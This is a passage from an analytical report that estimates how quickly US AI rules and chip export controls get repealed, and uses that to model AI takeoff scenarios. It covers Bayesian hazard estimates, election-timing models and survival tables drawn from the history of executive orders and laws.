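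The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule but, in the same rule, began to require licenses for chips bound for data centers that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing power, and for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

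| Date | Action | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Tighter |
| January 13, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with most compliance due on May 15 | Tighter |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Looser |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce Department stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Looser in practice |
| January 2026 | BIS ends its presumption against licensing Nvidia H200-class chips for China | Looser |
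| September 29, 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign a safety accord | Tighter, but voluntary |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule | Both |

The last five actions all took place under one president. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

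### A rate from one executive order

Suppose that strict rules face a constant repeal hazard of h a year. The chance of seeing n repeals in T years under strict rules is then proportional to

h^n × exp(−hT)

For Executive Order 14110, n = 1 and T = 448/365.25 = 1.23 years. The value of h that makes this record most likely is n/T, or 0.82 a year. Many other values make it almost as likely, so the estimate should be a distribution instead of a single number.

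A gamma distribution is a convenient choice for the prior (the modeller's belief before seeing the data) because the belief afterward is then a gamma distribution too. A prior with shape 0.5 and rate 0 is very weak, equivalent to half a repeal observed over zero years. Adding the data gives a shape of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and a rate of 1.23, so the mean is 1.5/1.23 = 1.2 repeals a year, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 3.8. The record is therefore consistent with a rule like this one lasting an average of anywhere from three months to eleven years.

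On January 19, 2025, with no repeal yet, the same method would have given a mean of 0.41 a year. The repeal the next day tripled that estimate. A rule still in force adds to T without adding to n, so leaving out surviving rules overstates the hazard, as with the earlier count of failed arms control treaties.

Adding more repeals from the same day would not improve the estimate much. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) notes that Executive Order 14148 rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. A change of president caused all 78 repeals, so a modeller who treated them as independent would count a single election 78 times.

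### How the coding changes the count

The estimate also depends on what counts as a strict rule. The table shows it under four ways of coding the record up to December 5, 2026, using the same weak prior for each.

| What counts as strict | Switches after October 30, 2023 | Years under strict rules | Repeals | Repeal hazard per year, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 only | 1 | 1.23 | 1 | 1.2 (0.09 to 3.8) |
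| The order or the voluntary accord | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.1 (0.08 to 3.3) |
| The order, the Diffusion Rule or the November 2026 rule, until enforcement stops | 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.95 (0.07 to 3.0) |
| The same three, until formal repeal | 0 | 3.10 | 0 | 0.16 (0 to 0.8) |

The last coding contains no repeal because, on paper, some strict rule was always in force. The Diffusion Rule took effect a week before Trump revoked the order, and the new chip rule replaced the Diffusion Rule on the day of its formal repeal. The estimated hazard is less than a seventh of that in the first row, although the underlying events are the same.

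For a model of how fast AI develops, enforcement is usually a better guide than legal status, because a rule that nobody enforces restrains few companies. Even coding by enforcement overstates the Diffusion Rule's effect, since the department stopped enforcing it before most companies had to comply. Legal status matters more in a model where companies respond to rules they expect to be enforced. While the rule remained legally in effect, the department could have resumed enforcement, and a cautious exporter might have kept following it, as Laird advised.

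Voluntary commitments are just as hard to count. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". A company can also abandon a voluntary position gradually, leaving no date to record. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

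Counting the accord barely changes the repeal hazard but more than triples the enactment rate. If only binding rules count, there has been no new order on developers in the 1.87 years since the revocation, and the same method gives an enactment rate of 0.27 a year. If the accord counts, there has been one enactment in 1.69 years, which gives a rate of 0.89. With these means, the formula for the two-state chain implies that rules are strict 18% of the time in the long run if only binding rules count and 46% if the accord counts too.

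Some rules are suspended without being repealed. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, a change not specific to AI. About six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. In a model where rules are either in force or repealed, this episode has to be coded as a repeal after 41 days or as no change. A third state for postponed rules, with a scheduled end date, describes it better.

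The November 2026 rule tightened some controls and removed others, which is a reason to use more than one governance variable. Duties on US developers and limits on chip exports have changed separately, and a single number for strictness would hide that.

### What larger samples show

Executive orders have a much longer record. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used data from 1937 to 2013 and found support for the idea that orders are more likely to end when a later president disagrees with them. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

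Spread over a four-year term, 11% is a hazard of 2.9% a year, about one fortieth of the estimate from the AI order. A modeller can combine the two by using a prior with the same shape of 0.5 but a mean of 2.9% a year, which is equivalent to having seen half a revocation in 17 years. Adding the AI order then gives a mean of 8% a year and an interval from 0.6% to 25%. The choice of prior changes the estimated mean by a factor of fifteen, much more than the choice among the codings in the table.

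Neither prior is clearly right. Many executive orders deal with routine administration that no successor would bother to reverse, whereas Order 14110 was a campaign issue. Some revocations only clear out old orders. In 1986, a single order by President Reagan revoked more than 360 that his administration called obsolete or inactive. The average order therefore seems a poor guide to a contested AI rule.

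The historical rate may also be out of date. Obama rescinded nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On one day in 2025, Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda. That count includes types of action that the earlier counts leave out, but the jump is large enough to suggest that new presidents now reverse more of their predecessors' actions.

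Whether an order is revoked also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky separate orders whose effects are hard to undo, such as those that sell land or release secrets, from those that need continued enforcement. Presidents revoked 21% of the first kind and 30% of the second. A requirement to report safety tests needs continued enforcement. An order that leased federal land for data centers would be harder to reverse, and so would one that published safety research, because later presidents could not make the research secret again.

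Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist, tracked landmark US laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and summarized the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell. Divided government lowered the risk by 25%, and continued control of at least one chamber by the party that passed the law lowered it by 20%. Ragusa estimated a 52% chance of some repeal of the 2010 health care law within the next two-year Congress if Republicans won only the House.

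That is a hazard of 37% a year, but Ragusa counted the repeal of any one provision, and he estimated that the law had about 1,300 provisions. If all of them were equally at risk and independent, the hazard for each would be only about 0.03% a year. A model of AI laws likewise needs the hazard for the provisions that slow development, which could be very different from the hazard for the law as a whole.

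The health care law also shows that counting only full repeals would miss important partial reversals. The law survives, but Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. Scheffler attributes this partly to tradeoffs between getting a law passed and making it hard to undo. AI laws that pass only because of late compliance dates or weak enforcement may be vulnerable for the same reason.

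Berry, Burden and Howell's 2010 work on federal programs, which Lowande and Poznansky build on, links a program's survival to party politics at enactment and afterward. It is less useful for judging how hard a program is to dismantle, which it takes as given. Most AI rules today are probably easy to dismantle, since few agencies or industries depend on them yet.

Close referendums allow a cleaner comparison, because measures that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed. Among more than 800 US state policies that went to close votes since 1900, passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. In the two-state chain, a gap of at least 40 points after a century implies that the repeal and enactment rates add up to at most 0.9% a year.

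These state policies were the most durable, but they are probably the worst guide to how long AI rules will last. Policies that attracted more public interest before or after the vote persisted less, and AI attracts a great deal of public interest. State policies also do not face pressure from a rival country that is racing ahead.

### An election clock

Some policies change only when the presidency changes party. Lowande and Poznansky describe one example, the Mexico City policy, which denies US aid to foreign organizations that provide abortions. After Reagan introduced it, every change of party reversed it: Clinton ended it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama ended it, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden ended it. The policy was in force for about 20 years and ended three times, so a constant annual rate of repeal would be 0.15. But the chance of repeal was zero for up to eight years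 and then close to certain within days of the other party taking office.

To build this into a model, let c be the chance that an election changes the president's party, p the chance that the new party then repeals the rule, and r the yearly hazard from everything else. After t years and N inaugurations, the rule survives with probability

exp(−rt) × (1 − c × p)^N

The party in the White House changed in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, so c is about 0.58. If every change of party ended the rule and nothing else could, the rule would have a 42% chance of surviving each inauguration. Averaged over four years, that is a hazard of 0.22 a year. The 0.25 used in the small model earlier was an arbitrary round number, but it is close to this case.

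Under a constant hazard of 0.22 per year, a strict rule has a 72% chance of lasting through a 1.5-year takeoff, whenever the takeoff begins. Under the clock, which allows reversals only at inaugurations, a rule that takes effect just after an inauguration is certain to last that long, while one that takes effect just before has a 42% chance. A takeoff forecast therefore needs the simulated takeoff's start date as well as its length.

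Counting inaugurations gives another way to read the Plan A team's estimate of a 50% chance of breakdown in ten years. An agreement that began in 2029, after that January's inauguration, would face two more within ten years, in 2033 and 2037. If changes of party in Washington were the only danger, the estimate would mean that a party newly in power had about a 50% chance of abandoning the deal.

The chance of a change of party also varies. By a hand count of the same 19 elections, the party in power lost 3 of 10 after a single term and 8 of 9 after two or more. These samples are tiny, and the party in power lost after one term in both 2020 and 2024, so using 0.58 with a wide range around it is safer than using a rule based on terms in power.

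An election clock alone would be wrong. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents of the same party carried out most revocations, and that presidents revoked their own orders in 29% of cases. Chip rules since 2025 fit this pattern, because one administration both loosened and tightened them within two years. The hazard r should therefore be above zero.

Laws are reversed more slowly than executive orders. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012, shows that repeals spike when an ideologically unified majority takes power after a long time in the minority. A modeller could give a statute a lower p than an executive order, or let repeal happen only when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Either version needs one extra line in the month-by-month procedure described earlier, to add c × p to the chance of repeal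 in each inauguration month.

### An uncertain rate

So far each calculation of survival has used a single hazard, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 40. Averaging over that uncertainty changes the forecast, especially for long periods. Suppose that a rule has a 50% chance of lasting ten years. If the hazard is constant and known, the chance that it lasts twenty years is 0.5², or 25%. If instead the hazard is uncertain and has an exponential distribution with a mean of m, the chance of lasting t years is

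1/(1 + m × t)

An m of 0.1 also gives 50% at ten years, but 33% at twenty. At thirty years, the known hazard gives 12.5% and the uncertain one 25%. As with the survivors in the small model, the average hazard falls over time, here from 10% a year at the start to 5% a year after a decade.

This effect could partly explain why Lifland expects a Plan A agreement to be most fragile at first. The exponential spread gives a 33% chance of failure within five years, compared with 29% for the constant hazard and 35–40% in Lifland's estimate. The spread of hazards covers about half of the gap between the constant hazard and the middle of Lifland's range, without assuming that verification improves. The close referendums also suggest that rates are not constant, since constant rates would shrink a gap of 40 points after 20 years to about 1 point after a century.

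The hazard estimated from the one AI order has a wide spread, so using the full distribution instead of its mean makes a large difference. With the gamma distribution found above, a similar rule has a 30% chance of lasting 1.5 years, compared with 16% using only the mean hazard of 1.2 a year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 3.6% with the full distribution and about 1 in 200,000 with the mean.

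A simulation should draw the hazard once at the start of each run and use it for every strict spell in that run. Drawing a new hazard after each repeal would reset political stability at random each time and lose the difference between stable and unstable worlds. The exponential distribution of the hazard also implies that strict spells have an infinite mean length, much like the infinite mean in the model by Li and colleagues, so it is better to report medians and survival probabilities.

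### Expert judgement and a range to report

Experts know things that a base rate leaves out. Based on the historical record, in January 2025 an executive order facing an opposing president had about a 15% chance of being revoked during the next term. Anyone who had followed the campaign could have given Order 14110 a far higher chance. Evenett and colleagues also expected the new administration to maintain or intensify limits on China's access to AI technology. That forecast looked less accurate at first, as the department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule within four months and later relaxed licensing for H200 chips. The November 2026 rule then moved policy back toward what they had expected.

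A useful elicitation would name a specific rule and ask separately about formal repeal, an end to enforcement and a weakened version. Otherwise, experts who have different endings in mind will appear to disagree about the rate of reversal. The AI Now Institute describes growing pressure in the European Union to soften the effect of AI rules without changing their text, which a question about repeal alone would miss.

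Experts should also give probabilities for at least two dates. Suppose an expert gives a rule a 67% chance of lasting two years and a 33% chance of lasting eight. A constant hazard that fits the first answer would leave only a 20% chance at eight years, so the two answers together imply an uncertain or falling hazard. An exponential distribution over the hazard, with a mean of 0.25 a year, fits both. A third question, about the month after the next inauguration, would show how much of the risk the expert attributes to elections.

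State laws may provide better data. Evenett and colleagues report that states enacted 113 AI bills in 2024. Following those laws for two years would give about 226 law-years, compared with 1.23 for the federal order. If ten of them had ended by then, the estimated hazard under the weak prior would be 4.6% a year, with an interval from 2.3% to 7.8%. Many of the laws are narrow, and none resembles a pause on AI research, but the estimate would at least be based on AI laws. The Digital Policy Alert, a public database of digital policy changes that Fritz leads, might be a starting point.

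Until then, a modeller can run the simulation at several hazards and show all the results. The chances below assume a constant hazard.

| Repeal hazard per year | Basis | Lasts 1.5 years | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Average executive order | 96% | 91% | 74% |
| 0.07 | Plan A team's estimate for an agreement | 90% | 81% | 50% |
| 0.22 | Every change of party ends the rule | 72% | 52% | 11% |
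| 0.82 | The one AI order | 29% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

The treaty counts and most of the risks inferred from Chinese exports fall within the first three rows. For a rule that a US president makes alone, 0.22 with election timing is a reasonable central case, since the one AI order on record ended at the first change of party. For an international agreement, 0.07 is a better starting point. The last row rests on a single event and works best as a stress test. If a model's main conclusion holds across the first three rows, the modeller can report it without deciding which rate is right. If the conclusion changes between 0.07 and 0.22, it depends on a rate that nobody has yet measured for AI.
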